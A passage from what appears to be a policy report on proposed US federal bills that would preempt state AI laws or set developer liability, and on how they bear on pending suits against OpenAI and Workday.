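Later proposals have been narrower. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, tried for months to find a Democrat who would support preemption before Trahan agreed, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers their June draft. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced later, would stop states from adding certain catastrophic risk and transparency obligations for developers. AB 316 would seem to survive that wording, because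 it governs what a defendant may argue in court.

Another draft, the Trump America AI Act, would impose a duty of care on developers and preempt some state laws. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) says the bill's savings clause, which preserves other law, may leave a lot of room for general state statutes such as consumer protection laws.

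A ban that reached state liability law would affect the pending cases more than any of the five bills would. The ChatGPT suits rest mostly on state law, as do the California claims against Workday and the wiretap claims over AI that answers the phone. Mobley's federal claims against Workday would continue.

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Hawley's two bills have Democratic partners, so they may do better in the new Congress than under Republican control. At his September hearing, most Republican members stressed competition with China. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which has the AI AGENT Act, published a framework for catastrophic AI risks in October. That senator is now in line to lead the committee. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump's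 signature. A plausible compromise would trade limited preemption for clearer federal liability, and Trahan has worked on both parts.

The courts will probably answer several of the main questions first. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) warned that judges and state legislators lack the tools to make the rules consistent, but judges have cases to decide in the meantime. OpenAI's request to dismiss the Florida shooting suits is pending, and the hearing on the Workday collective is only about two months after the new Congress meets.
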